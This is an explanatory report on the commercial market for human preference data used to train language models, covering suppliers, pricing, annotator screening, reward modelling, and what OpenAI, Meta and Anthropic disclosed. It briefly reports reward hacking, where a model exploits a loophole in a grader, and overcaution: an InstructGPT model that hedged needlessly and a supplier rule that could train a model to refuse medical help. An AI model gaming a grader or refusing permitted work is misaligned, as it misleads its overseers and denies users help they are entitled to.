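# Commercial suppliers of human preference data for language models: the market and what developers disclose about it

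## How human preference data is made and sold

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining does not produce a usable assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a Meta model fresh from pretraining that was prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar. Developers, the companies that train these models, correct this with further training, and part of the material comes from annotators, people paid to write, compare and grade answers. Many annotators work through suppliers, companies that sell human-made training data or the labour that makes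 it.

Instruction data pairs a prompt with a good answer that a person has written or edited, and the model learns to imitate the answer. Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Much of the appeal of preference data is that people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

Models now write many of the answers to instructions that people used to write. Lambert judges that they do this better than most people can at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. It is less settled whether models can replace people for preference data. An AI judgement costs less than a cent and a human one a dollar or more, yet leading developers still pay for human judgements and regard them as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias,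 while a model's are consistent but systematically biased. Nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control over a finished product, so developers pay the higher price partly because the industry believes it does.

### One comparison, from order to model

A developer whose model handles tenants' legal questions badly, for example, might want to buy preference comparisons to fix this. In Lambert's account of such purchases, finding a supplier can depend on personal contacts, because good annotators are scarce and suppliers favour buyers with large budgets and famous names. Work in high demand, such as mathematics and code, must be booked weeks ahead. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which matters to anyone who later wants to study it.

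The developer also has to provide the answers that annotators compare. Comparisons are most useful for training when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in their phrasing and errors. Annotators therefore compare answers from the developer's current model, and their comparisons become less useful as that model changes.

The buyer and supplier then agree on annotation guidelines, the instructions for annotators on what counts as a better answer. These long documents set priorities and cover awkward cases. For the tenancy questions, they might rank legal accuracy above friendliness and include a rule for when both answers contain a mistake. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call the choice of instructions arbitrary and say they knew of no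 public research on how different instructions would have changed the resulting models.

Suppose an annotator must choose between two answers to a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because the floor is scuffed. Answer A, in four sentences, explains that landlords usually cannot charge for ordinary wear and advises the tenant to check the local rules. Answer B is longer and warmer but cites a statute that does not exist. An annotator who looks up the statute picks A, but one who skims may well pick B, since this kind of data has a known bias toward longer answers.

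Annotators usually compare two answers on a scale, which has either five points with a tie in the middle or an even number of points to rule out ties. Anthropic's early system used eight points. Training commonly uses only which answer the annotator preferred and discards how strongly they preferred it. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since the annotator only had to judge it better than the other one.

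The supplier's reviewers check the work and send it to the developer, typically in weekly batches. Lambert describes an illustrative six-week contract worth about $500,000. The early batches help clear up misunderstandings, and the developer discards more of them than of the later ones. By week four or five the data should visibly improve the model, but it does not always do so. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model.

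With the batch in hand, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, r. The standard assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice, regardless of who the annotator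 was or why they made that choice. If the reward model already scores answer A one point above answer B, a vote for A carries a penalty of 0.31, and a mistaken vote for B from an annotator who skimmed the answers carries 1.31. The mistaken vote also shifts the scores nearly three times as much as the correct one, in the wrong direction.

In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, the developer trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs, but they depend on the votes just as much.

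Suppliers now sell rubrics and training environments as well as comparisons. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader, often another language model, uses to check answers. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for an investment firm, reports that professionals in the relevant field have written rubrics for the supplier Surge AI. In the training methods that Lambert describes, a language model generally writes a separate rubric for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five items, each from a different culture and period, while its softer principles include clarity and engaging language. A training environment consists of a simulated setting (such as a copy of a spreadsheet program), tasks to carry out there, and an automatic or rubric-based check of the result. The model makes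 many attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A comparison covers only two particular answers, but a rubric or an environment can be used to grade new ones, so it stays useful for longer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that developers buy simulated websites once, often for about $20,000 each, and reuse them for later models. Any faults in a rubric or an environment also persist for as long as it is used. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, found that the interviewees' chief worry was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a loophole in the grader without doing the task.

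### Suppliers and units of sale

A developer can get human preference data from an outsourcing firm, a crowd platform, an expert marketplace or a team of its own. Outsourcing firms such as TELUS Digital and Sama employ or contract workers and deliver a service to the client. Crowd platforms offer tasks to a large pool of remote independent contractors. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, points out that these contractors are paid for a task only if the client approves the result.

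Expert marketplaces recruit people with credentials, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, and match them to projects. Contrary Research puts Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake, Turing and micro1 in this group. Joining one is similar to applying for a job. At Mercor, an AI voice agent conducts a 20-minute video interview, and candidates who pass do not have to qualify again for similar roles.

Developers that build in-house teams avoid paying the supplier's margin, keep their training priorities private and can draw on their own expertise in fields such as AI research. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently shifted substantially towards in-house teams. Suppliers can still staff a big project faster than a developer can hire.

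Sources apply these categories differently. Silva lists Mercor as a crowd platform and Appen as an outsourcing firm, while Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Appen as a platform for microtasks. A company can also run several business models at once, and a developer can buy from every type of supplier.

The unit of sale determines who bears the cost of bad work. A developer that buys hours pays for slow and careless ones too. If it buys accepted tasks, the supplier carries that risk, and a supplier that pays annotators on the same terms passes the risk on to them. The supplier Labelbox advertises a version of these terms in *Inside the data factory* (2024), where it says customers pay only for data that meets an agreed level of quality. A buyer can inspect a finished dataset before paying, but the guidelines are someone else's. In preference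 data the answers are too, and they may come from models quite unlike the buyer's own. Exclusivity costs extra. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an environment sold to one customer is priced at roughly four to five times as much as one that several customers share.

Suppliers can charge customers on one basis and pay annotators on another. According to Contrary Research, Surge AI charges by the project, while its recruiting site advertises hourly pay. The way annotators are paid affects data quality. Casper and colleagues note that payment per example rewards cutting corners. Hourly pay weakens that incentive, but it also gives annotators less reason to work quickly.

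### Checking the work

Suppliers mix test items with known answers into annotators' ordinary tasks and use them to score the annotators. Label Studio, which makes labelling software, recommends drawing these items from a large pool so that annotators cannot memorise or share them, and automatically pausing anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

For preference data, these test items need careful selection. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who gives a task proper attention with probability θ and otherwise chooses at random. If attentive people choose answer A with probability p, this annotator chooses it with probability θp + (1 − θ)/2. When 95 per cent of attentive people agree on a pair, a fully attentive annotator picks the favourite 95 per cent of the time and a half-attentive one about 73 per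 cent, so a few dozen such items are enough to distinguish them. On a pair that splits attentive people 55 to 45, the figures are 55 and 52.5 per cent, and the supplier would need more than a hundred times as many items. Good test items must therefore have a near-certain answer, and they must also look like ordinary tasks. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, items of this kind revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey check, which tells people to tick a particular box.

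Such items detect inattention, but they are a very weak test of an annotator's judgement on close calls, where a developer most needs a person.

Duplicate labelling partly fills the gap. At Labelbox, two annotators do the same task without seeing each other's work, software compares the results, and an expert settles any difference. Other projects take a majority vote, bring in a third annotator, hold a discussion or give more weight to reliable annotators. These methods are among the categories used in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers report their annotation. The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators make the same choice. Many projects prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Labelbox treats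 0.8 and above as satisfactory and anything under 0.67 as poor.

Both high and low agreement between annotators can mislead. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering post from Qure.ai, describes three people who all mishear the same muffled word and so agree perfectly on a wrong answer. In the tenancy example, two annotators who skimmed would agree on the answer with the invented statute. Low agreement may reflect a real difference of taste. Labelbox attributes it mostly to poor instructions or training, which makes sense for a company whose job is to apply a customer's guidelines consistently. But guidelines strict enough to remove all disagreement would also remove the annotators' own preferences.

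Annotators' work passes through layers of review. Senior annotators make spot checks, and language models increasingly do the first pass. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check every annotation against the project's rules and human experts take the difficult cases. Other software looks for machine-written text and for patterns of use that suggest low effort. Scale AI says that its customers accept 97 per cent of its data on first delivery. This is stronger evidence of customer satisfaction than of correct labels, since customers can only reject the faults they find. If developers pay for human judgements because models share systematic biases, using a model to screen those judgements may let the same biases back in.

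### Why the buyer cannot easily verify the data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, identify two reasons why preference data is harder to check than labels on photographs. First, there is usually no true answer, because two people may legitimately prefer different things. Second, the finished model's performance is a late and noisy signal of any one annotator's effort, because training mixes the work of many annotators and evaluation spreads over dozens of measures. They cite estimates of noise above 20 per cent in many preference datasets. If a model fails to improve, the developer cannot tell from that result alone whether the data it bought or its own training process is at fault.

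The standard remedy is to have experts redo a sample, but an expert's disagreement with an annotator may again be a matter of taste. The same paper proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This check catches random clicking but would miss an annotator who consistently picks the longer answer.

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem because the buyer pays for effort it cannot observe. Contracts help, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of inspections. In the paper's model, the buyer inspects n items and pays according to the result. If the buyer pays a fixed bonus for passing a test, the loss compared with perfect observation is proportional to 1/√(n log n), so halving it takes nearly four times as many inspections. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss is proportional to 1/n, so halving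 it takes only twice as many.

Chatbots have made the problem worse. Dias found workers on a Meta project, run through Appen, who had about 90 seconds to classify each post and often used ChatGPT for help. They were checking content rather than giving preferences, but the same temptation exists wherever pay depends on speed. A developer might then pay human rates for preferences generated by another model. Lambert also reports that suppliers have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted to provide until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

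### The chain of contracts

The supplier that signs the contract with a developer often recruits annotators through a separate platform with a different name. Scale AI recruits through Outlier, and Surge AI through DataAnnotation, whose site does not mention Surge by name, according to Contrary Research.

The developer knows its supplier, the guidelines and the data it received, but it relies largely on the supplier to report who the annotators were, what they earned and how long they took. The supplier knows the client and can learn much from the guidelines about what the client is trying to improve. That information is sensitive when the supplier also serves the client's rivals. The supplier may know little about what happens after delivery. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how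 much they used them to generate examples for imitation.

Annotators know the least about the projects they work on. Dias, who spent a year mapping the platforms, found that projects very commonly have a nickname instead of the client's name. One on TELUS's platform was called "Spoofy Doo". Workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the training materials are confidential. The German development agency GIZ (2026) reports that many data workers in much of South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have no written terms of employment.

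Outsiders have to reconstruct the supply chain from scattered sources. Silva used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of them apparently working for Amazon. The true number is probably higher. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used to develop their models.

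## InstructGPT and Llama 2: what two developers published about their annotators

Two developers have described their annotation in unusual detail. In March 2022 OpenAI explained how it had used human feedback to turn GPT-3, its pretrained model, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In July 2023 Meta published a similar account of Llama 2, a family of models that outsiders could download. The models are long obsolete, but the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still cites OpenAI's annotation guidelines as the popular example and Meta's weekly batches as an example of a delivery schedule.

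### The InstructGPT annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. They trained the annotators, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

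OpenAI screened candidates with a test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers by quality and wrote their own answers to a few delicate prompts. Its researchers had labelled the flagging and ranking items themselves, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. For the written answers, they looked for an average score of 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. The thresholds were soft, and OpenAI made the final choice subjectively.

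The project used three sets of training prompts:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by annotators | Sent by customers | What annotators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote a good answer |
| Preference data | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine model answers |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing: the reward model scored the answers |

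The first figure overstates how much annotators wrote, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by varying the sample questions and answers attached to it. The second understates how many comparisons the researchers obtained. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before ties are removed. But pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted (memorised its training data) in a single pass, so they had to process each ranking as a unit.

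Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the data also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they gave no figure. Annotators still preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

Annotators agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. If we assume, for simplicity, that each annotator picks the group's preferred answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be about 84 per cent, and roughly one vote in six would go to the answer most annotators would reject. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person because of cost, so the reward model could not distinguish these votes from the rest.

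OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers to evaluate the models, without giving them the screening test. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time. The two groups may have judged different items, but the agreement rates don't suggest that the screening made annotators more consistent.

Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, and more than half of the team may not have replied. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities at 22 per cent each, or four people, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, but Ouyang and colleagues do not give the rate.

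### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues name the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers include themselves, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because it was trained on their prompts, though the annotators could not see what a customer wanted an answer for. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. The researchers do not claim to have captured human values in general, and they say explicitly that they are not presenting any of these groups as the right source of preferences.

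One experiment measured how much the choice of annotators mattered. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had been trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6 per cent of the time, so swapping annotators within this pool made little difference. The result is weak evidence about people outside the pool, because everyone in the experiment came through the same suppliers and followed the same researchers' instructions.

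The instructions probably mattered more. OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction caused the hedging, but they did not test this explanation.

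OpenAI also changed the priorities partway through. Annotators producing the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness came first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The guidelines reproduced in the paper are the ones for the evaluations, so their order of priorities is the reverse of the one used for InstructGPT's training data.

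### Llama 2's instruction data

Meta bought far more data than OpenAI had. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta started with public instruction data, of which millions of examples were available, but found much of it too uniform and too poor in quality, especially for teaching dialogue. Meta set this data aside, collected several thousand better examples through suppliers and saw its results "notably improved". It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

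They give no scores for that claim, but the InstructGPT paper reports some for a similar comparison. Its researchers trained GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples of each. Annotators compared each model with GPT-3 trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 examples of instruction data, and preferred the FLAN model about 30 per cent of the time and the T0 model about 27 per cent. The test favoured OpenAI's data, since the prompts came from its own customers and its own annotators did the judging. Public collections of that period also leaned towards tasks that software can mark, such as classification, while well over half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The results are therefore good evidence that a small dataset resembling the product's real use beats a huge one that doesn't, but weaker evidence that paid data is better in general.

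Touvron and colleagues observed that data bought from different platforms and suppliers led to "markedly different" performance in the finished model. They do not say which suppliers did well, so another developer choosing between the same companies would have to pay to find out.

To check quality, the team compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model trained on such data. The model's answers were often just as good, so there was little benefit in writing more, and Meta shifted its annotators towards comparing answers. Touvron and colleagues also favoured comparisons because a model that imitates written answers picks up the careless ones along with the good and cannot exceed the best writers on the team, a limit that training on comparisons does not have.

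### Fourteen weekly batches of comparisons

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose one. Over 14 weekly batches they produced 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta added about 1.5 million public comparisons, including roughly 166,000 that Anthropic had collected in 2022. The public comparisons did no visible harm, unlike the public instruction data, and the team kept them.

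Annotators also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta kept these ratings and used them to add a margin, m, to the reward model's usual penalty:

penalty = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin increases with the strength of the stated preference. When the chosen answer is already one point ahead, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69 and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta tried both margins for "significantly better" pairs, with smaller ones for weaker preferences. On helpfulness comparisons, margins raised the reward model's agreement with annotators' choices only slightly, from 62.5 per cent to 63.0 per cent at best.

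The ratings were more useful for showing where the reward model failed. On helpfulness comparisons, Meta's final reward model agreed with annotators on 81 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55 per cent of the "negligibly better or unsure" pairs, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Pairs in the second group became much more common during the project because the model producing the answers improved each week, and annotators more often had to choose between two good ones.

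Meanwhile, the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as Meta took on more annotators and they got faster. The final four batches contain 55 per cent of the total. Meta therefore bought the most data when the typical comparison was hardest to judge. The later data may still have been worth the money, since the reward model's accuracy was still rising when collection ended.

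Meta chose its annotators much as OpenAI did, by testing whether they shared its standards. Candidates took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers, and in the third, match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they had to write answers to at least six prompts.

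Meta also left comparisons out of the safety data if the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer safer answers anyway. That is a reasonable policy for a product, but it means the data partly reflects what Meta believed people prefer.

The Llama 2 paper's appendix on annotation describes these tests in detail and summarises the guidelines for written answers. It does not name a supplier or give the annotators' number, nationalities or pay. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper provides all of these details except pay.

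### What the comparisons would cost

Lambert's 2026 prices, a dollar or more for a human judgement and less than a cent for an AI one, give a rough idea of what Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons would cost. The human price can even exceed $10 per prompt, so the table includes that figure too:

| Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|
| Human, $1 per comparison | $1.4 million |
| Human, $10 per conversation, with a comparison at each of 3.9 turns | $3.6 million |
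| Human, $10 per comparison | $14.2 million |
| AI, under $0.01 per comparison | under $14,200 |

The $10 figure appears twice because one prompt can produce more than one comparison. Conversations in Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns. If the buyer pays $10 for a whole conversation and gets a comparison at every turn, each comparison costs about $2.56. If each turn counts as a new prompt, each comparison costs the full $10. The distinction matters even more for rankings like those in InstructGPT. At $10 a prompt, OpenAI's 33,207 rankings would have cost about $330,000, or between 28 cents and $1.67 for each pair, but the pairs overlap, so the price per pair makes the data look somewhat cheaper than it is.

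The table also applies 2026 prices to work done by 2023 and counts one paid judgement per comparison. It leaves out volume discounts, Meta's own staff, the cost of running the models and any data that Meta bought and discarded. The bottom of the range is probably too low, because the annotators wrote the prompts as well as choosing between answers. If writing a prompt and choosing an answer took five minutes, a price of $1 would give the supplier $12 an hour to cover the annotator, the reviewers and its own share.

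Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a July 2023 post by the same writer, estimated the cost at market rates when the model came out. Its summary gives about $25 million for preference data, but its main text gives more than $8 million, corrected from $20 million after a mix-up between prompts and comparisons. The corrected figure is about $5.60 per comparison, well within the range above. A few million dollars, perhaps somewhat over ten, seems a fair guess for the market price of Meta's comparisons.

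### Human and AI judgements compared

At these prices, a human judgement costs at least 100 times as much as an AI one, and more than 1,000 times as much at the top of the range. Lambert expects the gap to widen because human labour costs stay roughly constant while models get better and cheaper.

Price alone does not settle whether to buy human or model judgments. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to pick the better answer in pairs that Meta's annotators had already judged. It matched their choice on 58.6 per cent of the helpfulness pairs, while Meta's own reward model, trained on the annotators' earlier choices, matched it on 63.2 per cent. On safety the figures were 58.1 and 64.5 per cent. Paying annotators therefore gave Meta something in 2023 that it could not have got by simply asking GPT-4. But the test measured agreement with Meta's annotators, which favours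 a model trained on their choices, and GPT-4 had only a one-line instruction. Today's models are also far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what a developer should buy now.

Early research found that AI feedback could replace human feedback entirely, at least on chat tasks. According to Lambert, later work that tested a wider range of skills got the best results when people labelled the difficult items and a model labelled the rest. A developer can give most of its labelling to AI and still spend most of its labelling budget with suppliers. If Meta had sent people a tenth of its comparisons at $1 each and given the rest to a model at one cent each, the human labels would have cost about $142,000 and the AI labels about $13,000. The human labels would have taken 92 per cent of the budget, and more if the harder items cost over $1 each.

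### What later documents add

Meta published its methods again in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which calls the annotation process similar to Llama 2's. The paper describes six rounds of annotation, each with new comparisons between answers from two different models. Some of the data now included three ranked answers, with an edited version first, the answer the annotator had chosen second, and the rejected one third. Prompts and answers were longer on average, which Meta took as a sign that the tasks were more complex.

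*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no information in Meta's follow-up work on how the company used preference data to train its models. If that work includes the Llama 3 paper, the finding is overstated, because the paper describes the rounds and rankings.

OpenAI's account has shrunk much further. The company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its GPT-5.2 models, covers the sources of training data in one sentence, which lists public material, licensed material and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Although a system card would not be expected to reproduce a screening test as a research paper might, the section on training data also omits suppliers, headcount and quantities. Because the sentence groups paid trainers with users and staff, a reader cannot tell how much of the human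 data OpenAI bought.

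## Anthropic and Surge AI: who writes the instructions that annotators follow

OpenAI and Meta hired annotators who agreed with their researchers and gave them detailed instructions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at first mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains that the researchers wanted to test training techniques and did not want to prescribe definitions. Anthropic later used Surge AI to collect human feedback. In 2025, a leak revealed that annotators on an Anthropic project had been following a list of rules that Anthropic says it had never seen.

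### The helpful-and-harmless data of 2022

Annotators chatted with an Anthropic model about any task that it could do in text. At each turn the model offered two answers, the annotator picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer. For the helpfulness data, annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming") and picked the more harmful answer.

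Anthropic first invited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. About 20 of them produced some 80 per cent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they did not select annotators for choosing the right answers. They also added annotators from Upwork, bringing the core group to about 30, half from each platform.

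The Upwork annotators earned an hourly rate, while the Mechanical Turk annotators earned a fee per task. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk half of the core group produced 80 to 85 per cent of its comparisons, partly because per-task pay encouraged quick conversations. The researchers found it easier to get very good conversations from people on hourly pay.

The basic instructions fitted in a pop-up window. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one that they had checked more intensively. Annotators on the helpfulness task could also open a longer page of advice, which warned them that the model invented facts, websites and statistics. In one example, a user asked about flights from Dallas to Atlanta, and an answer quoting a fare of $317 was "terrible" because the model could not know the price. Despite such warnings, annotators often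 preferred answers with broken links.

On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63 per cent of the time. They called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. They also had annotators review one another's conversations, but those who chose difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so ranking annotators by agreement would have penalised them for taking on harder conversations.

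The reward model nevertheless learned much of what the researchers wanted. On Anthropic's own test of helpful, honest and harmless choices it scored 86 per cent, against an average of 75 per cent for people. It was confidently wrong on three items, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case it gave the higher score to an explanation of American presidential elections that stated the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on answers from models, so the test was harder than the comparisons it usually made.

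Bai and colleagues instructed red-teamers to always pick the more harmful answer, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The researchers later came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have annotators pick the better answer. They could trace the problem to the instruction because they had written it themselves.

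The collection contains roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming. Anthropic released the helpfulness data with the paper and promised to release the rest later. Meta added comparisons from this collection to its own for Llama 2. Since the paper also reproduces much of the instructions, outsiders can compare what Anthropic asked for with what annotators chose.

### Surge AI

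Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had worked on content moderation and recommendation systems at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where he repeatedly struggled to get good human labels in quantity. According to Contrary Research, he left Twitter in 2020 and started Surge with "a couple million" dollars of savings. The company was profitable almost from the start and has never taken outside investment. OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022.

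Contrary Research puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, while the company told the business magazine Inc. that it was $1 billion. Surge has published nothing more recent, and without outside shareholders it has little reason to. Neither figure shows how much went to annotators. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year, so these two customers may have provided about a fifth of revenue. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors.

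Surge has more than a million annotators in 50 countries. In August 2026 its recruiting site, DataAnnotation, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as law and medicine. When asked in 2023 whether it owned DataAnnotation, Surge did not answer, saying that its clients required confidentiality. In 2025 Chen explained the secrecy differently, saying the company had been too busy to talk about its work.

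In an undated account of its work for Anthropic, Surge AI says Anthropic handed over work it had been doing itself because recruiting skilled annotators was laborious and building labelling tools took researchers away from their own work. According to Surge, Anthropic had tried several other platforms but could not get the quality it needed. The account is an advertisement, but it includes an endorsement from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder and a co-author of the 2022 paper, who calls Surge "an excellent partner".

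One advantage Surge offers is that Anthropic's researchers can launch new jobs "without spending months writing long guidelines". It is unclear who decides the cases that a short guideline doesn't cover. In 2022 the annotators decided for themselves, and Anthropic's researchers discussed awkward examples with them every day in a chat room. Surge had about 250 employees in 2024, one for every several thousand registered annotators. Even if most of those annotators are inactive, a company operating at this scale needs written rules.

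### The leaks of July 2025

Two sets of Surge's rules became public within days of each other, both because Surge had left documents on Google's servers open to anyone with the link.

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes the first, an 83-page guide to what chatbots may say on sensitive subjects. Its introduction told annotators that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and that anyone who kept marking answers they personally found acceptable as unsafe was probably misreading the rules. Under the rules, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could describe in general terms how people break into office buildings. The guide prohibited medical advice altogether and told annotators to prefer responses that referred the user to a professional. It also told them to mark claims about AI taking over the world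 as "Unrelated to Safety".

Surge replied that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", but the guide was last updated in July 2024, a year before the leak. It addressed annotators directly, although they could have been working on a research project. The guide is good evidence of the kind of decision that a supplier's guidelines can contain, but Inc. did not link it to any particular customer, so it is not evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude.

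The second leak did concern Claude. Business Insider's *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (2025) describes a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's annotators could or could not use on an Anthropic project. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted sites, including Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, ten American universities and a list of United Nations treaties. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 forbidden sites, including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

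An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the document "was created by a third-party vendor without our involvement". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had not known of it until that day and could not vouch for its contents. Surge declined to comment on who had made the list. It locked the files and said that it restricts access to documents by project "where possible".

Nobody has explained why the list divided websites as it did. Tom's Guide suggests the reason was copyright or licensing, and Reddit was then suing Anthropic over its alleged use of Reddit's data. But many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their content for training. Licensing also doesn't obviously explain why the list permitted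 Harvard and forbade Stanford.

Other project documents show that Surge was helping Claude to sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. A list of sources could particularly affect citation accuracy. If annotators use medical journals and never Reddit threads, this training includes no examples of how to handle a Reddit thread. If the better answer usually cites a permitted site, a reward model may learn to favour the site's name whether or not the citation supports the claim. The effect on Claude is unknown and may have been slight, since pretraining covers far more of the web.

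### Rules that the developer has not read

Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic says it did not know about the website list before the leak, so no version published before then could have mentioned it. To find out what annotators were rewarding, a reader would have needed Surge's files as well.

This matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, because annotators' choices affect training in the same way whether they reflect Anthropic's stated aims or a rule that someone at Surge added to save time. If Surge's ban on medical advice had applied to a project for a developer that wanted a useful medical assistant, annotators who followed their instructions correctly would have taught the model to refuse.

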